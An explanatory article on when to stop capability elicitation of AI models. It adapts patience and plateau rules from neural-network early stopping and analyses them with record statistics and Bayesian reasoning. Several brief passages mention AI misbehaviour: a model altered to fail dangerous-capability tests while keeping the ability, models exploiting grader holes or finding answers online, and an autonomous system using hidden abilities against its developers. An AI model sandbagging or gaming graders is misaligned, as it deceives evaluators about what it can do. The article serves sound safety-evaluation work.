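# Plateau and patience rules for ending capability elicitation

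## What capability elicitation is and why someone has to end it

Capability elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a trained AI model can give on a task. Companies that build large language models, government institutes and independent testers all do this, often to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. They reword the instructions, give the model tools, let it work for longer, write programs around it, and sometimes fine-tune it (train it a little further, for instance on examples of the task). They measure performance again after each change. The score can change greatly even without fine-tuning, when the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same.

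Suppose, for example, that a tester gives a model a hundred problems, each asking for the product of two eight-digit numbers. If the tester asks only for the answer, the model has to write the first digit of the product before any working, and it gets perhaps 5 problems right. If the tester asks for the partial products and their sum before the answer, the score might rise to 60, with most of the remaining errors being slips in carrying. This written working is called a chain of thought. Then the tester puts the model inside a scaffold, a program that lets a model act in a loop and use tools. The model writes a line of Python, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model copies out the result. The score is now 99. These figures are made up, but the ordering is what one would expect.

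The scores of 5, 60 and 99 each measure the model in a particular setup, so none of them is the model's real score on its own. That setup is called a *configuration*, and it consists of the model, the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words) and the budget. An *attempt* is one new configuration that the evaluator tries and scores. Repeating the same configuration gives another *run*, which does not count as an attempt, although much of the benchmark literature uses "attempt" for any single try at a task. Configurations that share a basic idea, such as direct-answer prompts or tool-using agents, form a *method family*. The multiplication tester made three attempts, each from a different family, whereas ten rewordings of the bare prompt would have been ten attempts from the same family.

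Real cases can be just as lopsided. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows (bugs that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data). Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single try and 100% when it had several. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites the same work as an improvement of up to 20 times and credits tool use and chain of thought, among other techniques. The original 5% was far below what people could get out of GPT-4 Turbo, though because the changes were made together, the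 results don't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning and how much from the tools.

### Why evaluators look for the upper end

Not every evaluation needs the best score a model can reach. The newest official definition of elicitation, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls for eliciting abilities to the level that the evaluation's purpose requires, which need not be the upper bound. The guide comes from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. For example, a firm choosing an assistant for its customers wants to know how the model performs with the prompts and tools those customers will encounter, and a score from an elaborate research scaffold would mislead it.

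Whether a model is dangerous depends less on what a typical user can get from it than on what the most determined user can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. It cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Shah and colleagues define elicitation as finding the score that represents what the model can do with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out".

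They give three reasons for active elicitation. If somebody steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, a little fine-tuning removes the safeguards, so a test of the safeguarded model doesn't measure what the model can do without them. Even if the weights stay private, outsiders keep finding new techniques, and a developer who released a model after light elicitation may learn later that it had too little protection. Someone may also have altered the model so that it fails the tests while keeping the ability, and active elicitation can check for this.

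Suppose the evaluators have tried many configurations and the model still scores below the level that would worry them. If they stop here, their decision to stop becomes part of their argument to the people deciding on release that the model cannot do the task with comparable effort, meaning the effort a real attacker would put in. Shah and colleagues call this argument an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting.

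That claim is much harder to support than its opposite. If S(c) is the score of configuration c and T is the score at which the capability becomes worrying, an evaluator can show that the model has the capability by finding one configuration with S(c) ≥ T. Someone should read the transcript, since models sometimes find the answers online or exploit a hole in the grader, but no further evidence is needed. To show that the model lacks the capability, the evaluator has to establish that S(c) < T for every configuration that an attacker could reach with comparable effort. The evaluator has scored perhaps a few dozen of these and has to infer that the rest would also score below T.

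Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that failing to elicit a capability is not by itself strong evidence that the model lacks it. A success gives a lower bound on capability, they say, but there is no principled method for telling whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

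The words "with comparable effort" weaken this objection considerably, and Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. If the danger is human misuse, evaluators only have to consider what humans can elicit, so in principle a team that elicits more than any attacker could clear a model. The team might manage this because it can fine-tune the model or has a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any team does this well today. The team would also lose its advantage if the weights leaked, and a team that can outdo amateurs may not be able to outdo a state. The words don't weaken the objection at all for a system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

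A safety margin also helps developers argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, a weak early language model, as an example of one that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone builds around it. With stronger models, it is hard to rule out that better scaffolds will later make them dangerous, so developers who make this argument have to show a large margin. How large is a matter of judgement, but one scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score by 66 points.

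None of this determines when the evaluator should stop. In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues observe that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". They consider one conservative policy, putting in more quality-weighted effort than a threat actor would, but judge it likely too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave open the question of how much elicitation is appropriate.

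Their own definition suggests matching the effort of a motivated bad actor, but nobody can observe that effort. Under one developer's safety framework, the resources spent on elicitation should be extrapolated to those available to the actors in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this framework, gave the developer 75% on this point and asked for more detail on what resources those actors were assumed to have. An effort standard of this kind defines what the search is for, but a team that has written twenty prompts can't use it to decide whether to write another.

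The team has to decide when to stop, because the search will not end by itself. Every attempt takes staff time and computation, and outside testers may have a model for only days or weeks before its release.

### The plateau rule

A common way to decide is to watch the scores and act when they go flat. Let S(i) be the score of the i-th attempt. The *best-so-far score* after t attempts is the highest of them:

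B(t) = max{S(1), S(2), …, S(t)}

B(t) can rise or stay level, and it never falls, since a bad attempt does not undo a good one. The evaluator fixes two numbers in advance. One is the *patience* k, a name borrowed from model training, which is how many attempts may pass without sufficient gain. The other is the *minimum improvement* δ, the smallest rise that counts as a gain. The rule is then to act at attempt t if

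B(t) − B(t−k) < δ

The evaluator acts when the last k attempts together have raised the best score by less than δ. Such a run of attempts is a *plateau*. The evaluator can first apply the rule at attempt k + 1, because before then there is no B(t−k) to compare with.

With k = 4 and δ = 2 percentage points, an invented search might go like this:

| Attempt t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
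| Score S(t), % | 31 | 38 | 36 | 44 | 43 | 41 | 45 | 44 |
| Best so far B(t) | 31 | 38 | 38 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| B(t) − B(t−4) | – | – | – | – | 13 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Attempts 5 and 6 don't improve the best score, but the search continues because the window still contains earlier gains. Attempt 7 raises the best score by one point. At attempt 8, the rise over the last four attempts is one point, which is less than δ, so the evaluator ends the search.

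Acting on the rule can mean stopping, moving to a different method family, or going through the failures looking for ones that more work could fix, which is roughly METR's procedure (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities). The rule only determines when to act. A plateau reflects only the configurations that were tried, so if all eight attempts above were rewordings of one prompt, it shows only that rewording had stopped raising the score. The multiplication tester could have reworded the bare prompt until the score levelled off at around 5, and the rule would have triggered correctly even though adding one scaffold would have raised the score to 99.

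The scores in such a table should come from a *tuning set*, the tasks that the evaluator uses while trying configurations. The highest of many scores is partly due to luck on those tasks, so the published score has to come from a separate *evaluation set* that the evaluator uses once, at the end. NAAIMES counts failing to keep the two apart among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, plus an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items to try by hand, though it adds that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentage. It also asks evaluators to record what they changed at each iteration, why, and what happened to the results. Without that record, nobody outside the team can reconstruct B(t) or judge whether k was long enough.

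### Three levels of stopping

People use "plateaued" to describe performance in different activities, which causes much confusion. The rule above applies to the search over configurations, where each step tries a new prompt, tool or scaffold. Evaluators also have to decide when to stop repeating one configuration and when to end a single long agent run.

Evaluators repeat trials because a model's output varies. NAAIMES notes that it varies even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests, and recommends several trials per item to reduce the uncertainty. With repetition, the quantity that plateaus is usually an average. After enough runs the estimate settles, and further runs would only make it slightly more precise.

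In a long run, an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, writing code, testing it and trying something else, and its progress can stall partway. The agent can also end the work with a *stop response*, a message that declares the task finished or impossible while budget remains. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) found in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* that agents working on known software flaws often stopped this way and could achieve more when the program around them made them continue.

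A plateau at one of these levels does not imply a plateau at the others. Running the bare multiplication prompt a thousand times would give an excellent estimate of its 5% success rate but no information about how the model performs with Python. A stalled agent run shows only that this run, with its accumulated history and mistaken assumptions, has stopped making progress; a fresh run of the same configuration may take another route in its first ten steps. Likewise, a plateau across scaffolds does not rule out gains from longer runs. Suppose a team tries twenty scaffolds, gives each agent fifty steps, and sees no gain after the eighth scaffold. The scaffolds may be equivalent, or fifty steps may be too few for any of them, in which case the plateau reflects the step limit.

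GPT-4 Turbo's score rose at two of the levels. A new configuration raised it from 5% to 71%, and then more tries at the same flaws raised it to 100%. An evaluator who had settled on the scaffold and allowed one try per flaw would have missed the last 29 points, even without overlooking a better prompt.

That case also shows where the levels overlap. If the published score counts a task as solved when the model succeeds at least once in, say, ten tries, the number of tries is part of the budget and therefore part of the configuration. Going from ten tries to a hundred is then a new attempt. If the score is an average over runs, the extra ninety only make it more precise. So a reader told that "performance plateaued after extensive elicitation" needs to know what the team was varying and what it was holding fixed when the score went flat.

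## Early stopping and patience in model training

The plateau rule comes from neural network training, where engineers have long used it to decide when to stop a run. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the program runs the network on some examples from a *training set*, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers), and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*.

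After enough epochs, a network can start to memorise the quirks of its training examples, including any mistakes in their labels. When this overfitting happens, error on the training examples keeps falling while error on new examples rises. To detect it, engineers measure error on a *validation set* that they never train on, and they keep a separate *test set* for the end. Elicitation uses a tuning set and an evaluation set for the same reason.

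*Early stopping* ends training around the point where the validation error stops falling. After each epoch the program measures that error. If it is the lowest so far, the program saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and sets a counter to zero. If not, it adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches the patience, the program ends training and goes back to the saved checkpoint. Here is an invented run with a patience of 3:

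| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error, % | 40 | 31 | 26 | 27 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 25 | 27 |
| Lowest so far | 40 | 31 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Epochs without gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A program that stopped at the first rise, in epoch 4, would have kept the network from epoch 3, with an error of 26%. With a patience of 3, training continues, reaches 24% in epoch 6 and ends after epoch 9, when the program restores the weights from epoch 6. The last three epochs contribute nothing to the final network, but Bengio (2012), in *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures*, treats such extra training as unavoidable, because one has to train past the best point to find out that the error is unlikely to go lower. The rule can still miss a later improvement, such as a drop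 to 20% in epoch 10.

### Prechelt's stopping criteria

Real validation error curves can have many local minima, unlike the smooth U that introductory texts tend to draw, on which almost any stopping rule works. Prechelt (1998), in *Early Stopping*, plotted the curve for a small network that he trained on a dataset about glass. It has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205, but there is already a deep one at epoch 45. Training to epoch 400 would take about seven times as long as stopping soon after epoch 45, and would give a validation error 1.1% lower.

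Prechelt compared three kinds of rule. Let E_va(t) be the validation error after epoch t, and E_opt(t) the lowest validation error up to then. The *generalization loss* is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest:

GL(t) = 100 × (E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1)

A GL rule ends training as soon as GL(t) exceeds a threshold α. In the invented run, GL is 100 × (26/24 − 1) ≈ 8.3 in epoch 7, so a rule with α = 5 would end training there, two epochs before the patience rule does.

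Prechelt thought that a network whose training error is still dropping quickly has a better chance of recovering from a rise in validation error. His *progress quotient* allows for this. He divided training into strips of five epochs and defined the progress over a strip as

P(t) = 1000 × (average training error in the strip / lowest training error in the strip − 1)

A PQ rule ends training when GL(t) / P(t) > α. Suppose the training error goes 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 over one strip. The average is 18 and the lowest is 16, so P is 125, and a GL of 5 gives a quotient of 0.04. In a later strip, the error might go 10.2, 10.1, 10.1, 10.0, 10.0. P is then 8, and the same GL of 5 gives a quotient of about 0.63. With α = 0.5, training would continue after the first strip and stop after the second.

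The remaining kind of rule, UP, counts *successive increases* in validation error, regardless of their size. UP with s = 2 ends training when the error has risen over two strips in a row. This resembles patience, but UP compares each error with the previous one rather than the best so far, so the two rules can disagree. In the invented run, if each epoch counts as a strip, the error rises in epochs 7 and 9 but dips in epoch 8, so UP with s = 2 would continue training after epoch 9.

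To compare the rules, Prechelt took 12 problems from a benchmark collection, with between 214 and 7,200 examples each, and divided each problem's examples in three different ways into training, validation and test sets. He trained 12 small network designs three times on each of the resulting 36 datasets, which makes 1,296 runs. In every run he recorded where each of 14 rules would have stopped and how well the network that it would have kept did on the test set. Since he applied all the rules to the same runs, the luck of a particular starting point could not favour one over another. These are five of the 14, with time and error relative to the GL rule with α = 2:

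| Rule | Training time | Test error | Runs in which it found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, s = 2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, α = 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP, s = 4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| PQ, α = 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP, s = 8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

"Lowest" in the last column means the lowest that any of the 14 rules found in that run. The slowest rules take about four times as long to train as the fastest rule and lower the test error by about 4% in relative terms, for example from 20% to a little over 19%. Even the slow rules missed the lowest validation error in at least a fifth of the runs, and much of their extra training time came after the best checkpoint.

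Prechelt therefore advised using a fast rule unless a small improvement is worth a large increase in training time. He found that no kind of rule had a big advantage over the others, though slower versions of any given rule tended to do slightly better. His networks were tiny by present standards and he used a single training algorithm, so the factor of four and the 4% can't be assumed to hold in other settings. The reason fast rules did so well is more important than those figures. The validation curves differed a great deal in shape, but the gap between the first local minimum and the later ones was never huge, so a rule that stopped too early usually lost little.

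### Patience that grows and patience that stays fixed

A fixed patience waits the same number of epochs after a gain at epoch 5 as after a gain at epoch 500. The code in *Getting Started*, from the Deep Learning Tutorials for Theano (an early deep-learning library), instead starts with a limit of 5,000 training steps. Whenever the validation error falls by enough at step t, the program raises the limit to 2t, if that is higher. A gain around step 4,000 extends the run to 8,000, and another around step 7,000 extends it to 14,000. If there are no further gains, training ends at step 14,000, with half of the run coming after the last gain. Bengio describes the same heuristic in general form, with the limit set to either t plus a constant or t times a constant. Multiplying fits the intuition that a run whose last gain came late may well have another late one.

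A patience value is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. A comment in the tutorials' code describes the patience value of 5,000 as a number of examples, but the loop counts minibatches, the small groups of examples used for each training step. With the tutorials' batches of 20, the program sees 100,000 examples before it can stop.

The program also has an improvement threshold. It extends the run only if the new error is below 99.5% of the previous best. It still saves the weights after a smaller gain, and the next error must then beat this new best by 0.5% to extend the run. Ten consecutive gains of 0.4% would therefore cut the error by nearly 4% without extending the run. The windowed rule B(t) − B(t−k) < δ would add those gains together. Both Bengio and the tutorials suggest that a test of statistical significance would be better than a fixed threshold, because whether a change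 in error is meaningful depends on the size of the validation set.

Patience is simpler in Keras' *EarlyStopping*, a ready-made tool in a widely used library for building neural networks. It stays fixed, and the engineer can adjust several things around it:

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| monitor | the quantity to follow | validation loss |
| patience | epochs without improvement before training ends | 0 |
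| min_delta | smallest change that counts as an improvement | 0 |
| baseline | a value that the model has to improve on | none |
| start_from_epoch | epochs to wait before monitoring begins | 0 |
| restore_best_weights | whether to go back to the best epoch at the end | no |

With a patience of 3, Keras' own example stops after four of its ten permitted epochs, because the first epoch sets the best value and the next three fail to beat it. The *min_delta* setting is the minimum improvement δ. If *baseline* is set to a known value and no epoch beats it, training lasts only as many epochs as the patience. The *start_from_epoch* setting allows for a warm-up period, so that a slow start does not use up the patience.

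Engineers can easily overlook the last default, which keeps the weights from the final epoch unless they switch *restore_best_weights* on. In the invented run, the program would keep the 27% network from epoch 9 and lose the 24% network from epoch 6, even though the stopping rule had worked as intended.

### Using a plateau to change the procedure

When validation error goes flat, an alternative to stopping is to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Keras' *ReduceLROnPlateau* does this automatically. If the steps are too large, the weights can jump back and forth across a good region without settling in it, and the error stays at about the same level. Smaller steps may then lower it further. According to the Keras documentation, models often benefit from dividing the learning rate by 2 to 10 once learning stagnates.

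The tool's example multiplies the learning rate by 0.2 after five epochs without improvement, down to a floor of 0.001. If a run started at 0.1, successive plateaus would lower the rate to 0.02, then 0.004, then the floor. A *cooldown* setting makes the program wait some epochs after each change before it resumes normal operation, so that the new rate has time to work. Bengio describes a cruder version, in which the learning rate stays constant until the training loss stops improving by more than a threshold, and then begins to fall.

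An engineer can combine early stopping with learning-rate reduction in one run and give early stopping the longer patience. A short plateau then triggers a lower learning rate, and training ends only if the lower rate doesn't help. Similarly, an elicitation team can respond to a plateau by switching to another method family and end the search only if that fails too.

### When the monitored score also ends the run

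An engineer who cares about accuracy might naturally monitor it on the validation set, save the checkpoint where it is highest, and stop training when it no longer rises. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. The tabular experiments trained small networks for up to 20,000 epochs, and the image experiments used a much deeper network.

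They trained every network for the full length and recorded its validation and test scores at each epoch. Then they chose a checkpoint in two ways. With full training, they picked the epoch with the best validation value in the whole run. With patience, they worked out where a rule with a patience of 20 would have stopped, and picked the best epoch up to that point. For either choice they calculated how much performance it had given up:

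gap = (m* − m) / m*

Here m is the test score of the chosen checkpoint, and m* is the best test score at any epoch of the same run. A gap of 0.2 means the chosen checkpoint scored 20% below the best one.

The figures below are 95th percentiles, so 5% of runs did at least this badly. The score is macro-F1, which measures how well the network recognises each class and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers, and C-Loss is an alternative that can be more robust to outliers and wrong labels.

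| Data and training loss | Monitored on the validation set | Gap, full training | Gap, patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, cross-entropy | macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |
| Tabular, cross-entropy | cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| Images, cross-entropy | macro-F1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Images, cross-entropy | cross-entropy | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Images, C-Loss | macro-F1 | 0.037 | 0.972 |
| Images, C-Loss | C-Loss | 0.246 | 0.443 |

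On the tabular data, macro-F1 was the better guide for picking a checkpoint from a finished run, but the worse one when it was also used to decide when to stop training. This is probably because macro-F1 changes only when the network changes its answer on some example. The network may spend twenty epochs giving the right answers slightly more probability, which lowers the cross-entropy each time, without changing any answer. Apicella and colleagues counted a tie as no improvement, so macro-F1 can stay flat long enough to exhaust the patience while the network is still learning.

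The image results are more uneven. With cross-entropy training, patience caused no drop in performance visible at three decimal places. With C-Loss training, stopping on macro-F1 produced a gap of 0.97, so in the worst runs the rule kept a network that had learned almost nothing. Patience probably ran out while the score was still flat at the start of training.

These numbers do not show that patience is a poor stopping rule in general. A patience of 20 is very short for a run of up to 20,000 epochs, and Apicella and colleagues say that other values could change the results. The gaps are also slightly overstated under both methods, because the best of thousands of test scores is partly luck. They found no criterion that was best in every case, but they did find that choosing a checkpoint and ending a run are separate decisions, and they suggest studying rules that use a different measure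 for each.

### Gains that come after the plateau

In some runs the validation score stays flat or gets worse for longer than any ordinary patience setting would allow, and then improves. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found this in networks trained on small, artificially generated datasets. In some cases a network went from chance level to perfect performance on new examples well after it had overfitted its training examples. The term *grokking* refers to this late jump.

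Growing patience does not help here because it grows only after a gain. If the score stays at chance from the start, a program with the Theano tutorials' settings stops at step 5,000. Power and colleagues found that smaller datasets need more and more training before the network generalises, so a longer fixed patience would have to be different for each dataset. But grokking seems to be rare in ordinary work, so someone training an everyday classifier has little reason to wait for it. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although the effect was relatively weak and appeared in a slightly non-standard setup.

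*Double descent* is a less extreme case. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) describes its epoch-wise form, in which the test loss falls while the model learns, rises while it overfits, and then falls again. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues first reported this for deep networks in *Deep double descent* (2019). *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains a similar pattern with model size, where larger models at first overfit more but beyond a certain threshold do better on new data again. Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesise that a model's effective complexity increases with training time, as *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) summarises. Training for longer would therefore have much the same effect as using a larger model.

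*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports runs of up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Test error fell, rose and fell again in the wider networks, but the narrower ones did not bring it down within the 4,000 epochs. An engineer can't tell from the rise alone whether the error will fall again, and a patience of 3 or 20 would usually end the run before a second fall came. Stopping early gives a worse network only if the second fall would go below the first minimum. Otherwise, it keeps the better network and saves a great deal of computation.

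### From epochs to attempts

Elicitation teams adopted the patience rule from model training, but their searches lack several of the conditions that make it work there. One is that continuing too long can do harm. Each training epoch overwrites the previous weights, so without a checkpoint, a good network from epoch 6 is lost by epoch 9. In elicitation, trying a fortieth prompt leaves the twelfth intact, and the separate evaluation set corrects for any tuning score inflated by luck.

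Overfitting, the original reason for early stopping, therefore gives an elicitation team no reason to stop. Even in training, it is a weaker reason than it seems once the program saves checkpoints. Apicella and colleagues trained their networks without stopping early, and on the tabular data they generally got smaller gaps than with patience, because they could return to an earlier checkpoint. The remaining reason to stop is cost, which is a good reason but isn't evidence of what the model can do.

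Each epoch also applies the same algorithm to the same data and moves the weights only a little, so results from the last twenty epochs are usually some guide to the next, though grokking is an exception. Elicitation attempts can differ much more from one another. Attempt 9 may be a reworded prompt and attempt 10 an agent that can run code, so earlier scores are a much poorer guide to later ones.

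The evaluator also chooses the order of elicitation attempts, whereas training epochs can only run in sequence. In the earlier example of an elicitation search, the rule ended the search at attempt 8. If the team had happened to try the 45% configuration first, the rule would have ended it at attempt 5, even with the same model and configurations.

Elicitation teams usually track the share of tasks solved, which has the same weakness as macro-F1. On a tuning set of 50 tasks, this score moves in increments of two percentage points. If an agent used to fail at the first step of a task and now fails at the last, it has made real progress, but its score hasn't changed.

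Researchers who study training can also measure what a stopping rule misses by training past the point where it would have stopped. Prechelt did this for the faster rules, and Apicella and colleagues did it by training to a fixed maximum number of epochs. An elicitation search has no equivalent endpoint. A team can learn something by running another twenty attempts past its stopping point, but it can't compare its result with the best possible configuration because nobody has a list of all the configurations. A patience of 5 or 10 in elicitation therefore lacks the kind of evidence that Prechelt collected for his rules.

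The largest difference is in the consequences of missing a gain. In Prechelt's runs, the missed gain was usually a few per cent of the error, but in elicitation it can be most of the score, as it was with GPT-4 Turbo's new scaffold. Training can also go badly wrong, as the gap of 0.97 shows, but a developer who wants a high score will investigate a terrible one on the test set. An under-elicited model also gets a low score, but on a test for dangerous capabilities a low score is reassuring. Nobody has the same motive to question it, so the model may be released with a capability that the evaluators stopped just short of finding.

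## What a run of flat attempts can show

Suppose an evaluator has made five attempts in a row without a gain and has to decide whether to make a sixth. The right decision depends on how gains arise in this search, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. The evaluator can still assume a model of how gains arise and work out what five flat attempts would imply under it, but three simple models lead to very different conclusions.

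### A constant chance of a gain

Assume that every attempt has the same probability p of raising the best score by at least δ, and that the attempts are independent of one another. The probability that k attempts in a row all fail is then

(1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of producing a gain, five attempts in a row will all fail 59% of the time. A team with a patience of 5 would stop after only 0.7 gains on average, even though one in ten further attempts would have succeeded however long it continued. The probability of an unbroken run of flat attempts falls below 5% only when the run reaches 29.

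Since the team doesn't know p, it is more useful to work backwards and find the values of p that would make k failures very surprising. Setting (1 − p)^k equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Flat attempts k | Chance of this run if p = 0.3 | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.05 | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 77% | 45% |
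| 10 | 3% | 35% | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12% | 36% | 14% |
| 50 | about 0 | 0.5% | 8% | 6% |

Five flat attempts in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a search in which nearly half of all attempts succeed. For a longer run of k flat attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/k, which statisticians call the rule of three. Getting that bound below 1% takes about 300 flat attempts.

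The bound is the highest success rate that the failures don't rule out, and the best guess is a good deal lower. If we start by treating every value of p as equally likely, the chance of a gain on the next attempt after k failures is 1/(k + 2), or one in seven after five failures. But this assumes an even chance of success before the first attempt, which is very optimistic for most searches. Neither number measures the size of a gain, since a rise of 2 points and a rise of 60 points both count as a success.

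The least realistic assumption here is that p stays fixed. Teams tend to find the easy improvements early, and a best score of 90% is harder to beat than one of 40%.

### Draws from one distribution

Suppose instead that each attempt's score is an independent draw from one continuous distribution. Attempt 100 is then as likely to score above 60% as attempt 1 was. Gains still become rarer, because a new best score has to beat every earlier one. Mathematicians call such a score a record. Chandler published the first study of records, and Rényi independently laid more theoretical foundations, according to *Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021).

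Among the first i attempts, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so attempt i sets a record with probability 1/i. As Godrèche and Luck (2008), in *A record-driven growth process*, explain, whether one attempt sets a record is independent of whether any other does. If the latest record came at attempt m, the chance that it still stands after attempt n is therefore the product of the chances that each attempt in between fails:

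m/(m+1) × (m+1)/(m+2) × … × (n−1)/n = m/n

A record set at attempt 10 survives to attempt 15 with probability 10/15, or 67%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. A patience of 5 would therefore end two thirds of such searches at attempt 15, even though the remaining configurations were as good as those at the start.

| Record set at attempt m | Chance that the next 5 are flat | Chance that the next m are flat | Flat attempts needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
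|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 38 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 95 |
| 10 | 67% | 50% | 190 |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 380 |
| 50 | 91% | 50% | 950 |

A rule with fixed patience is thus more likely to fire after a record the later that record comes. Making patience proportional to m corrects this. If k = c × m, the rule fires after a record with probability 1/(1 + c), however late the record came. The Theano tutorials extend a run to twice the step of its last gain, which means c = 1, so under this model their rule would fire after half of all records.

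Real scores can tie, and the plateau rule ignores gains smaller than δ. Both make flat stretches more common, so m/n is the minimum probability of one. If the scores in the earlier eight-attempt search had been independent draws, the four flat attempts that ended it would have happened at least half the time.

Under independence, the chance that attempt 16 sets a record is 1/16, whether the last five attempts were flat or attempt 15 has just set a record. An evaluator who knows only which attempts set records therefore can't use a flat run to predict whether the next attempt will set one any better than they could from the number of attempts so far.

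The scores themselves help show whether more attempts are likely to beat the record. *Approximately Optimal Spatial Design* (2020) notes that, given the record values, the waiting times between records follow geometric distributions. Each attempt therefore has a constant chance p of beating the current record, as in the constant-chance model, and p is the share of the score distribution above that record. If the best score is 45% and several others are at 43% or 44%, that share is probably not tiny. If the best score is far above all the others, more attempts of the same kind are unlikely to beat it soon.

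Krug's *Records in a changing world* shows that the expected wait for the next record is infinite, because the current record may by luck be very high. A team therefore can't set its patience to some multiple of the average wait. Krug also reviews the case where attempts improve over time, as they should if a team learns from its failures. If the average score rises steadily, the chance of a record stops falling and levels off. For example, if scores are scattered in a Gumbel distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of 0.8 points per attempt keeps the record rate at about 10%. A long flat run in such a search is evidence that the team has stopped improving its attempts. But percentage scores can't rise steadily forever, so this can hold only for part of a search.

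### Untried method families

Both models treat all attempts as the same kind of thing, but a search usually has method families that the team hasn't touched. Suppose a team has made 50 flat attempts at rewording prompts and has never let the model run code. It thinks there is a 20% chance that doing so would add 30 points. Let J be the event that this jump is available and F the 50 flat attempts. Bayes' rule gives

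P(J | F) = P(F | J) × P(J) / [P(F | J) × P(J) + P(F | not J) × P(not J)]

If the two families are independent, the flat attempts are equally likely with or without J, so P(F | J) and P(F | not J) cancel and P(J | F) equals P(J). The chance is still 20%, so the plateau hasn't reduced the expected gain from trying the new family, which is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. For another rewording, the upper bound on p after 50 failures is about 6%. If rewordings typically add 2 points when they work, the expected gain is at most about 0.12 points, roughly a fiftieth of the gain from the new family.

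Families are seldom fully independent. If the model lacks the knowledge that a task requires, prompts and tools may both fail, so failure with prompts makes failure with tools more likely. In other cases the failures point towards the new family. A model that sets up every calculation correctly and then slips in the arithmetic will resist any amount of rewording, but a calculator would probably fix it. The ratio L = P(F | J) / P(F | not J) measures how strongly the flat run bears on the untried family:

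| L | Meaning | Chance of the jump after 50 flat attempts | Expected gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the flat run is twice as likely if the jump exists | 33% | 10 |
| 1 | independent | 20% | 6 |
| 1/2 | half as likely | 11% | 3.3 |
| 1/4 | a quarter as likely | 6% | 1.8 |
| 1/10 | a tenth as likely | 2% | 0.7 |

Even at L = 1/10, the new family is worth more than the 51st rewording. The weak point in this calculation is the 20%, which is a judgement about something nobody has tried and can't be estimated from the flat run.

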